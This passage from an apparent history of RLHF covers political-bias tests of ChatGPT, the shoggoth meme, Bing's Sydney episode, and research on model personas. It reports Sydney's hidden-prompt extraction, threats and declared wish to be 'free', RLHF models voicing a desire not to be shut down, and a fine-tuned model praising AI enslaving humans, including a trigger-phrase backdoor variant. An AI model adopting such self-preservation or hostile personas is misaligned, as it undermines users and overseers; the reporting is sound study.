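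In the last experiment, the models wrote freely, for example in a blog post, but still had to take a clear stance. On 19 statements, GPT-3.5 switched from mostly agreeing in the multiple-choice format to mostly disagreeing, and it never switched the other way. This suggests that the multiple-choice format encouraged agreement regardless of a statement's content, which would distort any test whose statements are not evenly balanced. About two-thirds of the changes that affected the economic scale moved GPT-3.5 to the right.

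### What survives the objections

When Röttger and colleagues varied the wording for GPT-3.5 and a model from the French company Mistral, both models still landed in the left-libertarian quarter of the chart every time. Rozado's 2024 paper gave 11 political orientation tests to 24 conversational models. *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025) defends the Political Compass partly because the models' bias had the same direction across Rozado's tests. This consistency is a good reason to think the lean is more than a quirk of one questionnaire, though a weaker one than it appears if the tests share the same forced format.

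The direction of the lean is fairly well established for the GPT-3.5 models when they had to choose an answer, but a single score for "ChatGPT's ideology" is close to meaningless. The questionnaires also don't show whether the lean affected ordinary conversations. Narayanan and Kapoor thought bias in those conversations mattered most, because a chatbot could influence its users without declaring an opinion. Studying it requires records of real conversations, which OpenAI had but outside researchers did not.

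### Pre-training text and human feedback

Hartmann and colleagues suggested that the bias might come from the web text used in training, from the people who wrote and ranked answers, or from OpenAI's filters. Comparing base models with tuned ones helps separate the first two sources. *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023) included both kinds of model. It compared nine models' answers to 1,498 questions from Pew Research Center opinion polls with those of 60 groups of Americans.

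The team did not wait for the models to choose. They read off the probability that each model gave to each option and measured how far this distribution was from a group's actual answers:

match = 1 − (distance / (N − 1))

N is the number of options, and the distance is the average number of steps the answers must move along the scale to turn one distribution into the other. Suppose a group splits 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% over four options, and a model puts all its probability on the first. Then 30% of the answers are one step away, 20% two steps and 10% three, so the distance is 1 and the match is 0.67. A model that spread its probability evenly over all four options would score 0.83. The measure therefore favors a model with no firm answer over one that names the group's most popular view. This makes it risky to compare overall scores between models, and safer to compare one model's scores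 for two groups.

| Model | Base and tuning | Conservatives | Moderates | Liberals | Liberals minus conservatives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| davinci | GPT-3, none | 0.773 | 0.792 | 0.774 | 0.001 |
| text-davinci-001 | GPT-3, supervised | 0.707 | 0.716 | 0.715 | 0.008 |
| text-davinci-002 | GPT-3.5, supervised | 0.748 | 0.763 | 0.767 | 0.019 |
| text-davinci-003 | GPT-3.5, RLHF | 0.683 | 0.705 | 0.721 | 0.038 |

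The GPT-3 base model matched moderates best and liberals and conservatives about equally, so its training text alone did not produce a clear lean on these questions. The gap in favor of liberals doubled between text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003. Since both were built on GPT-3.5, the change to RLHF is the most likely reason. Santurkar and colleagues did not test ChatGPT, but text-davinci-003 was the most similar model on sale.

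In another respect, the tuned model resembled liberals less than the base model did, because it typically put more than 99% of its probability on one answer, while real liberals disagree among themselves. For instance, it gave Joe Biden an approval rate above 99%. Reinforcement learning may have amplified a mild political preference among labelers, much as it can amplify a preference for long answers. The lean also varied by topic, and even text-davinci-003 was closer to conservatives on religion.

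This evidence has the limits of any multiple-choice test. The team acknowledged that the lean might not appear in open conversation, and they ignored the option of refusing to answer when they calculated the match.

### Labelers, guidelines and refusals

If human feedback caused the shift, the labelers' views could be responsible. Santurkar and colleagues noted that the tuned OpenAI models were closest to liberal, well-educated and wealthier Americans. InstructGPT's labelers were mostly young, and many had college degrees. Hardly any were over 65, one of the groups the models matched worst. The team warned that they had found only a resemblance between the labelers and the groups the models matched best, because the people and data behind OpenAI's commercial models were not public. A model from another company, AI21 Labs, remained closest to moderates after tuning, so human feedback does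 not always have the same result.

Written instructions could make a model politically biased even if the labelers had no politics. A rule against hateful answers, for example, might lead a model to refuse one side's arguments on immigration more often than the other's. This may also explain the poems. Labelers who regarded Trump as controversial and Biden as an ordinary politician could have rewarded the model for refusing to write about Trump and for writing a poem about Biden, while believing they were following a neutral rule. OpenAI has not confirmed this explanation. Testing it would require the labelers' rankings and the full instructions, since the finished model's answers reflect only their combined effect.

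### What OpenAI promised in February 2023

OpenAI replied to its critics on 16 February 2023 in a post, *How should AI systems behave, and who should decide?*. It accepted that many complaints about biased or offensive answers were valid and had uncovered real limitations. It also explained that it had given written guidelines to the reviewers who rated the model's answers, rather than programming ChatGPT's opinions directly.

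OpenAI's guidelines for reviewers ranged from specific instructions, such as not to complete requests for illegal content, to broad ones, such as "avoid taking a position on controversial topics". OpenAI met its reviewers weekly to answer questions and clarify the rules. It published the part on political and controversial subjects, and said the guidelines told reviewers not to favor any political group. It described any bias that still emerged as a "bug".

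The published guidelines apparently dated from July 2022. If so, OpenAI wrote them before the complaints, which supports its claim that it never intended a political lean. It would also mean that the public was reading rules from before ChatGPT's launch. Boucher (2023), in *Response to OpenAI's How AI Systems Should Behave Who Gets to Decide*, asked for the current version.

A rule against taking positions is also hard to apply because someone must first decide which subjects are controversial. Reviewers will accept a plain answer to a question they consider settled but want both sides of one they consider open, so the results can be uneven even if no reviewer deliberately favors a party. OpenAI promised clearer instructions on bias and on "controversial figures and themes", and said it was working on a way to share information about its reviewers' demographics.

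OpenAI made three larger promises. It would improve ChatGPT's default behavior, reducing both unwarranted refusals and failures to refuse. It would let users customize the model within limits set by society, even to produce answers that OpenAI's staff strongly disagreed with. It would also seek public input on the defaults and limits, because many of these decisions "should be made collectively".

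The first two promises can conflict. OpenAI warned in the same post that too much customization could create sycophantic AIs that amplify what people already believe. Narayanan and Kapoor later called this a catch-22. A user who disliked ChatGPT's politics could tell it always to answer as a Republican or a Democrat, but doing so would reinforce that user's worldview.

### From guidelines to a measured target

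Customization is the promise OpenAI has most clearly kept. Users can now adjust ChatGPT's tone and give it standing instructions, and OpenAI's *Intellectual freedom by design* says these controls don't change the facts. The same post describes seeking public input through feedback sessions with users and civil society groups from across the political spectrum. These sessions let people comment on the rules, but OpenAI still makes the decisions, which falls short of making them collectively.

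The rules are now in the Model Spec, the long document on model behavior that Turley recommended to dissatisfied users. It makes objectivity the default and leaves the user in control. By 2025 OpenAI also had a commercial reason to show that its models met such a standard. That July, President Trump ordered federal agencies to buy only language models that were truth-seeking and ideologically neutral.

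OpenAI published its own test in October 2025, in *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs*. The test has about 500 questions, covering 100 topics from five political angles each. Questions about the Mexican border, for example, include a neutral one about security, humanitarian concerns and the economy, and one that describes the United States as being invaded and asks why the military isn't at the border. A grading model checks the answers for five faults: dismissing the user's view, amplifying it, presenting political opinions as the tested model's own, covering only one side, and refusing without good reason.

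OpenAI's evaluation addresses the main objections to the questionnaires, since the model can answer freely and a balanced answer counts as a success. On a scale from 0 to 1, where lower is better, OpenAI's older models o3 and GPT-4o scored 0.138 and 0.107 at worst, and its GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower. In OpenAI's data, emotionally charged liberal questions pulled the models further from objectivity than emotionally charged conservative ones did.

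The grader was GPT-5 thinking, one of the models being graded. OpenAI checked the grader's scores against sample answers written to the Model Spec's standard, but a grader from the same company may fail to detect a slant it shares with the models it grades. *OpenAI wants to stop ChatGPT from validating users' political views* (Edwards, 2025) argued that OpenAI was measuring something other than the objectivity it advertised. Two of the five faults do concern how the model treats the user, and a chatbot could avoid both while still presenting facts selectively.

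OpenAI also estimated that fewer than 0.01% of all ChatGPT responses showed any sign of political bias. Most responses have nothing to do with politics, so this figure is a poor measure of bias in those that do. If one response in 100 were political, up to 1% of the political ones could be biased.

### Tests outside OpenAI

Outside tests after 2023 have generally continued to find a lean to the left. In a study by the Stanford political economist Andrew Hall and two colleagues, both Republicans and Democrats perceived popular models' answers as left-leaning (Harrison 2025). The agreement is useful evidence because a lean that only Republicans perceived might reflect their own politics. The study also found that many models could be prompted to give more neutral answers, which more users trusted.

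*The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025, updated 2026) examined responses in real political conversations. Its score is the percentage of a model's responses that are liberal minus the percentage that are conservative, so a model with 20% liberal, 5% conservative and 75% neutral responses would score 15. Most models were neutral by default but leaned liberal overall, and on subjects such as racial equality and environmental policy they were liberal almost without exception. Grok, from Musk's company xAI, had a moderate average because it was strongly conservative on security and strongly liberal on social justice. Three language models classified the responses by majority vote, and they may share some of the biases the study measured.

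Anthropic, a rival of OpenAI, tests its own and other companies' models with pairs of matching requests from opposing political sides. This is a systematic version of the comparison that users attempted with the Trump and Biden poems. The test's weakness is that a company is again testing its own product.

*Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (2026) uses human judges instead. Its title implies a different standard, that people of different politics should approve of the answers equally. This standard suits the questions Rozado had in mind, which evidence alone can't settle. It works less well when the two sides disagree about a fact, because only one side may approve of the more accurate answer.

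## The shoggoth meme and what RLHF had changed

Researchers gave ChatGPT political questionnaires to find out which opinions it expressed. Other people argued over the more basic question of whether RLHF had changed the model itself or only how it came across to users. The best-known picture from that argument is a drawing of a many-eyed monster with a small smiley-face mask.

### The drawing

The monster in the drawing is a shoggoth, a creature H. P. Lovecraft invented for his horror novella *At the Mountains of Madness*. In the novella, an ancient race bred shoggoths as servants, but they eventually rebelled. They were shapeless masses that could form eyes and limbs as a task required. The shoggoth stands for the base model and the mask for post-training.

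The Twitter user TetraspaceWest posted the drawing on 30 December 2022, a month after ChatGPT's launch, according to Know Your Meme's *Shoggoth with Smiley Face*. Goujon and Ricci's study of how the meme spread, also titled *Shoggoth with Smiley Face*, dates it to the 31st, possibly because time zones differ. TetraspaceWest was replying to someone who had written that humans couldn't accept the truth about GPT-3, so they had modified it to be understandable. The drawing shows the same creature twice, bare under the label "GPT-3" and masked under "GPT-3 + RLHF". Goujon and Ricci point out that the label should have been GPT-3.5.

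TetraspaceWest called the creature an "eldritch" horror, using Lovecraft's word for ancient things beyond human understanding. But TetraspaceWest later told Kevin Roose of The New York Times that the drawing didn't necessarily mean the model was evil or sentient, only that its true nature might be unknowable.

On 5 February 2023 another user, anthrupad, posted a version that also diagrams the training process. The monster's body represents the base model, a human face growing out of it represents supervised fine-tuning, and the smiley, labeled "cherry on top", represents RLHF. The label refers to AI researcher Yann LeCun's comparison of machine learning to a cake in which reinforcement learning is only the cherry. Helen Toner, then on OpenAI's board, used this version in March to explain how developers train language models. Her thread got nearly 700,000 views.

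Elon Musk posted a shoggoth on 22 February with a caption that began "As an AI language model". According to Know Your Meme, the post got 72,000 likes before he deleted it, compared with about 600 for the original. Roose's article on the meme appeared in The New York Times on 30 May.

### A base model as a simulator

Much of the theory behind the meme comes from *Simulators*, an essay that the pseudonymous researcher janus published in September 2022, before ChatGPT was released. Earlier writers on AI safety had mostly imagined an agent that pursues a goal, an oracle that answers questions truthfully or a genie that carries out orders. Janus argued that GPT-3 was a text predictor rather than any of these, and that the text it produced could contain an agent, an oracle or anything else that people write about.

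The essay's main comparison is between the model and physics. Students obey the laws of physics whether they pass or fail an exam, but nobody concludes from the result that physics has or hasn't learned the material. Janus called the model a simulator and the characters in its text simulacra. A character can have goals and knowledge, or be stupid, without the same being true of the model. The essay mentions a user who got the right answer from GPT-3 by telling it to simulate a "supersmart" version of itself. On janus's account, the new prompt produced a different character, so a test of one character doesn't establish what the model can do.

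Janus also argued that a model trained to predict could simulate characters with any goals, at any level of competence up to its own limit. The training gives the model no obvious reason to adopt those goals itself. During next-token training, it never acts on anything and is never exposed to the results of what it writes, so it should have no preference for, say, making the world's text easier to predict.

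*Simulators* says little about post-training. Scott Alexander addressed it in January 2023, in a post illustrated with the drawing. Alexander wrote, in a passage Lambert quotes in *What's With the Shoggoths?*, that a model punished for simulating bad characters will start simulating good ones, until it "only ever simulates one character", the helpful, harmless and honest assistant. ChatGPT's statements about being a language model would then be what that character would say. They happen to be true, but a model rewarded for claiming to be Darth Vader would have learned to claim that instead.

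### Selecting a character or building one

The mathematics of RLHF partly supports this idea of selection. The formula for long and short answers also applies to characters, so training would eventually multiply a character's starting odds by e^(score difference/β), where β is again the strength of the drift penalty. Suppose a base model answers a question as a careful expert 10% of the time and as a careless forum poster 90% of the time, and the reward model scores the expert's answers 2 points higher. With β at 1, the expert's share rises to 45%. This is the same calculation as Bayes' rule, the standard way to update probabilities on new evidence. Training therefore amounts to telling the model that a good answer follows and letting it predict that answer.

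Developers have usually set β much lower, and Anthropic reported using 0.001 for an assistant in 2022. Even at 0.1, the odds in favor of the expert would be more than 50 million to one. A character that the base model wrote only once in a million answers would be favored by almost 500 to one if it scored 2 points higher than everything else. At that strength, RLHF can turn something the base model almost never wrote into the model's normal behavior, so "selecting" is a misleading word for it. Real training stops before reaching this result, so the formula can't show how much of ChatGPT's assistant was already present in GPT-3.5.

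### Bing Chat and Sydney

On 7 February 2023, two days after anthrupad posted the training diagram, Microsoft launched a new version of its search engine Bing for a limited group of testers. It answered questions in a chat window using an OpenAI model and web search. Within days, users got it to reveal some of its hidden instructions, including its internal code name, Sydney. AI Business' *Microsoft Curbs Bing AI Chatbot After Weird Behavior* reported that the chatbot gave Sydney as its real name.

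Testers soon began posting conversations in which Bing's chatbot became hostile or emotional. Prakash (2023) reported that it gave answers resembling human anger, fear and confusion. After a Washington Post journalist asked it several questions and then disclosed being a journalist, it wrote that it felt "betrayed and angry". TechFinitive's *Microsoft responds to Bing AI chat search engine ‘confusion’* describes the replies some users received as threatening.

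The most famous conversation was Roose's, which lasted about two hours. The chatbot told him that it wanted to be "free" and "alive", declared its love for him and insisted that he was unhappy in his marriage. According to Farrell and Shalizi's *Behold the AI shoggoth*, an acquaintance in the industry congratulated him on "glimpsing the shoggoth". The shoggoth drawing, which had circulated mainly among AI enthusiasts, now seemed to describe a newspaper columnist's experience.

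Microsoft responded on 17 February by limiting testers to five turns per session and 50 per day, where a turn is one question and one reply. It said that very long sessions could "confuse the underlying chat model" and admitted that it "didn't fully envision" some of the ways people were using the chatbot (Tech Wire Asia, *Why is Microsoft limiting Bing chatbot to only five questions per session?*). In the announcement, quoted in Neowin's *Bing Chat now has some hard daily and session turn limits*, Microsoft said that most people found their answers within five turns and that only about 1% of conversations had 50 or more messages.

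The following Tuesday, Microsoft raised the limits to six turns a session and 60 chats a day. It planned to allow 100 a day soon afterwards, according to Search Engine Land's *Bing limits chat sessions*.

The limits make sense because the model predicts each reply from the whole conversation so far, including its own messages. If it has already written several angry messages, another becomes likely. Ending the session removes those messages from the model's input but doesn't change the model, which could write the same things again if a new conversation led there.

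Roose's questions had also influenced the chatbot's answers. He had introduced the psychologist Carl Jung's idea of a "shadow self", the part of a personality that people hide, and asked the chatbot about its own. The web contains plenty of fiction about machines that long for freedom, and a model asked about a machine's hidden desires can easily continue that story. The conversation is therefore weak evidence of what the model wanted, if it wanted anything, though it strongly suggests that Microsoft had released an assistant whose character wasn't stable over a long conversation.

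### How Microsoft's model was tuned

At the time, Microsoft said only that Bing used a new OpenAI model, which Tom's Hardware's *Microsoft is Slowly Bringing Bing Chat Back* describes as "customized for search". In an April 2023 document, Microsoft (2023) named GPT-4 as one of the models behind the new Bing and said it had worked with GPT-4 for months before the model's public release in March. Testers had therefore been talking to some form of GPT-4 before OpenAI announced it. But neither company has published a full account of how that version was tuned, in particular how much RLHF it received.

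Some outside observers suspected that Microsoft had relied mainly on supervised fine-tuning, which would explain some of the behavior. A model trained to imitate good conversations gets few examples of recovering from a bad one, so after one strange reply it may have no trained behavior to return to. Schulman recalled that the early GPT-4 occasionally produced unhinged outputs, which also fits, though he didn't say that Microsoft had received that version.

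What Sydney shows about RLHF depends on how much of it the model had received. If it had received little or none, the contrast with ChatGPT would suggest that RLHF makes a large difference to an assistant's character. If it had received as much as ChatGPT, the episode would suggest that the effect is fragile. In either case, Sydney was not a raw base model. It had a name, a recognizable style and a habit of answering as a chatbot, while an untuned model would have been as likely to continue Roose's questions as to answer them. The shoggoth his acquaintance described was therefore another character that somebody had at least partly trained.

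### Whether anyone is behind the mask

People who took the drawing literally thought of RLHF as a thin covering over something alien. A commenter on Know Your Meme called the memes "entirely unironic attempts to communicate what these systems are" and warned that humanity was not on track to survive. Supporters of this view could point to how little training InstructGPT had needed and to the jailbreaks that still got around ChatGPT's refusals. The amount of training is a weak argument, because a small adjustment could completely change what a model does with abilities it already has, just as a short instruction can for a capable person.

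In March 2023 a writer on LessWrong, an online forum where many AI safety researchers post, raised a different objection, asking why people assumed there was a "real" shoggoth at all. The writer suggested that the model might be "just a pile of masks". One reader replied that this was why the creature had so many eyes. Another, Gwern Branwen, answered that masks don't compute anything, so something underneath must be producing the performance. Lambert includes this exchange in his history of the meme.

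Both sides have a point, because "something underneath" can mean two things. A network does compute every character's words, in ways nobody fully understands, but that doesn't mean it has a personality or plans of its own. In *Simulators*, janus had already rejected the idea of a role-player who secretly cares about playing roles, calling it an additional hypothesis with no evidence so far. People often present the essay and the drawing together, but they disagree on this point, because the drawing gives the simulator a body and dozens of eyes, which make it hard not to imagine that it is watching.

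Farrell and Shalizi kept the shoggoth but gave it a different meaning. They argued that language models resemble markets and bureaucracies, which are much older and also condense the knowledge of huge numbers of people into a form that others can use. A market can be powerful, hard to understand and indifferent to the people it affects without having a mind. Their version drops the idea of a hidden self but keeps much of what TetraspaceWest said the drawing was about.

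*Simulators* also had critics. A reply to *LLMs cannot usefully be moral patients*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, lists several, including the researcher Alex Turner, who thought that talk of "simulating" could give people "a false sense of understanding". Another criticism is that a predictor may need abilities that none of the writers it imitates used, and calling it a simulator of those writers can hide this. For example, the web probably contains lists in which the product of two large primes comes before the primes. Whoever made such a list only had to multiply, but a model that predicts it perfectly has to factor the product, which is far harder.

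### Christiano's defense of RLHF

Paul Christiano, who had worked on RLHF at OpenAI from 2017 and left in early 2021, defended that work in *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research* (2023), a month after the drawing appeared. He didn't claim that RLHF had solved alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend. He had expected from the start that it would run into two serious difficulties: people can't always judge the consequences of what a model does, and a model might behave well in training, then cause harm too quickly for anyone to correct it.

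He thought researchers should nevertheless build the basic method first. Many proposals for supervising more capable models, such as having AI systems debate each other in front of a human judge, also require models to learn from expensive human evaluations. Before 2017, most machine-learning researchers he talked to had considered that impractical. RLHF showed that it could work, and using RLHF would show which of the predicted failures occurred.

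Some critics argued that RLHF covers up problems, much as the meme's thin mask covers the shoggoth. Christiano agreed that it can produce behavior that looks fine but isn't. He answered that researchers can still train models without RLHF and compare them, and that RLHF also makes it easier to create realistic examples of the failure for study. This is a reasonable defense of the research, but it is less reassuring about products, because users of Bing or ChatGPT had no untuned version to compare with and couldn't tell which problems the tuning had removed and which it had hidden.

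Other critics thought RLHF had done harm by being useful. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, argued in the comments that ChatGPT had set off a race between Google and Microsoft and had an effect comparable to something like $10 billion of extra investment in AI capabilities. He attributed most of ChatGPT's success to RLHF, which he described as approximately the only difference from GPT-3.

Christiano replied that RLHF had brought only a modest improvement from text-davinci-002 to text-davinci-003. He gave more credit to the dialogue format, the easy public access and people's failure to notice how much models had improved since GPT-3. He thought supervised training on good dialogues would have had a very similar effect. He also expected that others would have developed RLHF anyway, writing that Schulman's team would "pretty obviously do this or something else equally good". He guessed that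 all his work on RLHF and early language models had brought powerful AI forward by perhaps a few days.

Christiano has the better case on the technical point, because ChatGPT had a new base model as well as RLHF, and Schulman thought that repeated supervised training could have come pretty close. Habryka's argument about the race doesn't depend on which method was responsible, but the size of the effect he describes depends on what would have happened without ChatGPT. If the public would have discovered how good these models were in March 2023, when GPT-4 came out, then ChatGPT brought that discovery forward by three and a half months, and RLHF is responsible for only part of that. The estimates of $10 billion and a few days are both guesses by people who had argued about the question for years, and neither came with a calculation that others could check.

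### Traits that grew with RLHF

If RLHF were only a thin mask, it should hide unwanted traits and leave other traits unchanged. Anthropic tested something close to this prediction in December 2022. In *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations*, Perez, Ringer and colleagues (2022) had language models write multiple-choice questions about many traits, from political views to a desire for more power, then compared models that differed in size and amount of RLHF.

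Models trained with more RLHF expressed firmer views on gun rights and immigration, and a greater desire not to be shut down. Nobody had set out to train either trait. The second can easily follow from a character built around being helpful, since an assistant can't help anyone once it is shut down. Larger models were also more likely to repeat a user's opinion back. This tendency was already present without RLHF, and RLHF didn't remove it.

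These results count against the idea that RLHF changes only a model's manners, and fit better with the view that it trains a character, including some traits the developers didn't choose. But the results come from questionnaires, which have the same weaknesses as the political tests. They show what the character says, and a model that selects "I would not want to be shut down" may do nothing to prevent a shutdown.

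### From insecure code to a villain

An accidental discovery gave stronger evidence that characters matter. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley, Tan and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote code with security flaws and didn't mention them. The examples contained nothing about philosophy or politics, yet the tuned model sometimes wrote that AI should enslave humans, gave dangerous advice and praised tyrants. About 20% of its answers to a selected set of open questions were of this kind, while the original GPT-4o gave none.

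The team then kept the flawed code but changed the request, so that the user asked for insecure code for a computer security class. The broad change disappeared, so the code alone can't explain it. A plausible explanation is that a malicious character would secretly write bad code, and the easiest way for the model to predict such code was to become more like that character in general. In another version, the model behaved badly only when a trigger phrase appeared in the prompt, so a single network could produce both characters and switch between them.

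Supporters of the thin-mask view can fairly point out how little further training it took to displace the assistant OpenAI had built. But the experiment doesn't show that the villain was the model's real self all along. The villain appeared because the researchers trained the model on a villain's behavior, and four out of five answers to the selected questions still didn't show it. The result best supports Alexander's version of the theory, in which tuning changes which character the model plays. It also shows that developers can change the character without meaning to.

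### Characters inside the network

Later researchers looked for these characters in the models' internal activity, the numbers that a network computes as it processes text. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI found a pattern of activity that became stronger in models trained on bad advice or bad code. In ordinary text, the pattern was strongest for quotations from morally questionable characters. Artificially increasing it made a normal model behave badly, and suppressing it made a misaligned model behave better. Training a misaligned model on a few hundred good examples was enough to restore the assistant's normal behavior.

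*The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) recorded the internal activity of three open models as they played 275 roles. The main direction of variation ran from assistant-like roles, such as consultants, to fantastical ones, such as ghosts. A similar direction existed in the base models, where it was associated with helpful human types. So post-training had apparently built the assistant partly from characters the models had learned from human writing, as *Simulators* would suggest.

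The models were also only loosely tied to the assistant persona. They stayed close to it in conversations about coding but moved away from it in emotional conversations and ones that pressed them about their own nature, and harmful answers became more likely as they did. This resembles what happened with Bing, where testers got ordinary search answers in short sessions and Sydney in long, personal ones. The team studied newer and different models, so the similarity can't establish what went wrong in 2023, but it makes Microsoft's explanation that long chats "confuse" the model more plausible.

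These studies support the claim that post-training selects and shapes a character, and that the network can still produce others. They give much less support to the idea of a hidden self. Each study started with characters or traits that people could name and then found the matching activity, so they could have missed a goal that belonged to the network as a whole and to none of its characters.

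## Rival laboratories and the demand for human feedback

Google announced its own chatbot, Bard, on 6 February 2023, a day before the new Bing opened to testers. Anthropic released its assistant, Claude, in March, and Meta released Llama 2-Chat in July. All three companies had worked on language models for years, but each now needed far more people to write, rate and compare answers. They came to use some of the same outside suppliers.

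### Google's "code red"

When ChatGPT came out, Google had already built LaMDA but was wary of offering it to the public. Grant and Metz, writing in The New York Times in December 2022, described two reasons for its caution. Advertising brought in more than 80% of Google's revenue, and someone who gets a complete answer from a chatbot has little reason to click on an ad. Chatbots also made false and offensive statements, which could hurt Google's reputation more than a small laboratory's.

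After ChatGPT launched, Google's managers evidently decided that waiting was the bigger risk. They declared a "code red", and chief executive Sundar Pichai reassigned staff from research, trust and safety, and other departments to develop and release AI products before a conference in May. Tabahriti reported in *Google called on cofounders Larry Page and Sergey Brin in ChatGPT fightback* that the company had also asked its two founders for help.

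Pichai announced Bard in a blog post that limited it at first to "trusted testers", according to NPR (2023). In one Google demonstration, Bard wrongly credited the James Webb Space Telescope with the first picture of a planet outside the solar system. Shares in Alphabet, Google's parent company, fell almost 9% after the launch, as Elias reported in *Google execs tell employees in testy all-hands meeting* (2023). Employees called the presentation "rushed" and "botched".

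Google had said it would bring its new AI to its products "starting with Search", where people expect facts. At a company meeting on 2 March, Bard's product lead, Jack Krawczyk, told staff that "Bard is not search" and described it as a creative companion. He conceded that Google couldn't stop people from using it to look things up.

Google had meanwhile put its own employees to work as labelers. Pichai asked each of them to spend two to four hours with Bard, according to *Google CEO Wants Employees To Fix Problematic Bard AI Chatbot* (Rowe, 2023). 9to5Google reported that the head of search, Prabhakar Raghavan, sent them a page of do's and don'ts for rewriting bad answers on topics they knew well. In return, they could earn a badge for their internal profiles.

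The rewritten answers could serve as demonstrations, like those OpenAI's labelers wrote for InstructGPT, and a large company can produce them quickly. If 1,000 employees each worked for three hours and took ten minutes per answer, they would write 18,000 answers, compared with InstructGPT's 13,000 demonstrations. They would also know their subjects better than most hired raters. But a few hours is too little time to train anyone, and 1,000 people will interpret a page of instructions in many ways.

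### Anthropic's unreleased assistant

Anthropic's founders included researchers who had led the training of GPT-3. According to the company's *Core views on AI safety* (2023), it trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022, before ChatGPT was public, and chose to use it for safety research instead of releasing it. Anthropic generally didn't publish work on making models more capable, because it didn't want to speed up progress in that area.

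Anthropic ran a closed beta of Claude in late 2022, according to a TechCrunch report quoted in beSpacific's *Anthropic launches Claude, a chatbot to rival OpenAI’s ChatGPT*. Notion, Quora, DuckDuckGo and other partners tested it for several months before the wider release on 14 March 2023, which Anthropic announced in *Introducing Claude* (2023). Organizations still had to request access to Claude, while anyone could use ChatGPT.

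Anthropic said it had begun deploying Claude because the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed. ChatGPT had presumably closed much of that gap. In the spring of 2022, Claude would have shown the public something new, but by March 2023 tens of millions of people had used a similar product.

NDTV reported that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, later said in a podcast interview that an early release could have pressured other companies to race without proper safety checks. It also reported that Anthropic lost its market lead by waiting. Both explanations come from the company, which benefits from a reputation for restraint. They are at least consistent with its 2023 statement that safety research must not speed up the deployment of dangerous technology.

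It is much less clear that the delay slowed anyone down. In a LessWrong discussion of *Anthropic's Core Views on AI Safety*, a commenter suggested, with only about 30% confidence, that OpenAI had built ChatGPT in substantial part because someone had seen or heard about a demonstration of Claude. This suggestion is hard to reconcile with Schulman's account, which traces ChatGPT to WebGPT, and with Kahn (2023), who wrote in *The inside story of ChatGPT* that work on the chatbot began in early 2022. News of Claude could still have influenced the release date, since some of OpenAI's team reportedly feared that a rival would launch first.

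### Llama 2 and its million comparisons

In early 2023, Meta offered researchers its first Llama, a base model. With Llama 2, it also released versions tuned for dialogue, for both research and commercial use. The paper *Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023) described the tuning in far more detail than OpenAI had for ChatGPT.

Meta started with supervised fine-tuning on public examples but found that many of them lacked variety or quality. It set aside millions of them, paid vendors to produce better ones, and stopped after collecting 27,540. Training on this smaller set notably improved the model. Meta then compared 180 human-written answers with the model's own and found the model's were often just as good, so it shifted more of its annotation effort from demonstrations to comparisons.

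For each comparison, an annotator wrote a prompt, read answers from two versions of the model, chose the better one and rated how much better it was on a four-point scale. The table compares Meta's collection with three earlier ones.

| Collection | Comparisons | Average turns per conversation |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's WebGPT | 13,333 | 1.0 |
| Anthropic, helpfulness and harmlessness | 166,353 | 3.0 |
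| OpenAI's summaries | 176,625 | 1.0 |
| Meta, helpfulness and safety | 1,418,091 | 3.9 |

InstructGPT is harder to compare because its labelers ranked four to nine answers to each of about 33,000 prompts. Those rankings yield between 198,000 and 1.2 million pairs, so Meta may have had only slightly more. But pairs from the same ranking overlap, since someone who puts answer A above B and B above C has already decided between A and C. Meta's annotators made each choice separately, so each pair gave the company much more information.

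Meta adapted InstructGPT's loss to make use of the four-step scale:

loss = −log σ( r(preferred) − r(rejected) − m )

The margin m is larger when the annotator strongly preferred one answer. Suppose the reward model scores the preferred answer 1 point higher. The loss is 0.31 without a margin, as in the InstructGPT example, and 0.69 with a margin of 1. The higher loss makes training push the two scores further apart for strong preferences than for slight ones.

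Meta trained separate reward models for helpfulness and safety, because a thorough answer about making a bomb could score well for helpfulness and badly for safety. The helpfulness model predicted annotators' choices 81% of the time when they had marked one answer as significantly better, but only 55% when they saw almost no difference. Its accuracy was still rising as Meta added data, which gave companies with enough money good reason to buy more comparisons.

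In Interconnects' *The state of post-training in 2025* (2025), Lambert estimated that one human comparison cost $5 to $20. At that price, Meta's 1.4 million comparisons would have cost $7 million to $28 million. He guessed that all of Llama 2's post-training cost $10 million to $20 million, so the comparisons probably cost something towards the lower end of that first range. Developers who couldn't afford this could train on ChatGPT's answers instead.

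### Why PPO was hard to reproduce

Public software for RLHF was available by the time Llama 2 came out. TRL, now maintained by Hugging Face, let programmers tune a language model with PPO without writing the algorithm themselves. CarperAI, an open research group, released trlX in 2022 to train larger models across many chips. In April 2023, Microsoft released DeepSpeed-Chat, which could run all three stages of the InstructGPT recipe from one script.

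These libraries saved a lot of programming, but PPO still typically required four models at once. They are the chat model in training, the frozen copy used to calculate the drift penalty, the reward model that scores finished answers, and a value model that predicts the score while an answer is still incomplete. PPO makes tokens more likely when they lead to a better result than the value model predicted.

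With four models of 7 billion parameters each, PPO needs about 252 gigabytes of memory, compared with 112 for supervised fine-tuning. The chat model and the value model are both in training, and each needs about 112 gigabytes, or 16 bytes per parameter with a common method, because the software also stores gradients and running averages. The other two models are frozen and take up 14 gigabytes each, at 2 bytes per parameter. The A100 chips Meta used hold 80 gigabytes each, so PPO would need at least four of them, compared with two for supervised fine-tuning, before counting the memory for processing the text.

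Mistakes were also harder to notice in PPO than in supervised fine-tuning, where a developer can check the model's predictions against known answers. A rising reward in PPO may mean that the model is improving, that it is exploiting the reward model or that the scoring code has a bug, and someone has to read the model's answers to find out which. Small decisions, such as how to scale the rewards, can also determine whether training works.

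Few outsiders had solved these problems by mid-2023. Lambert recalled in Interconnects that his first tutorial on the subject, taught that year, felt like a review of the InstructGPT paper, with no body of reproduced results to draw on. He wrote that the research community made substantial progress only in 2024.

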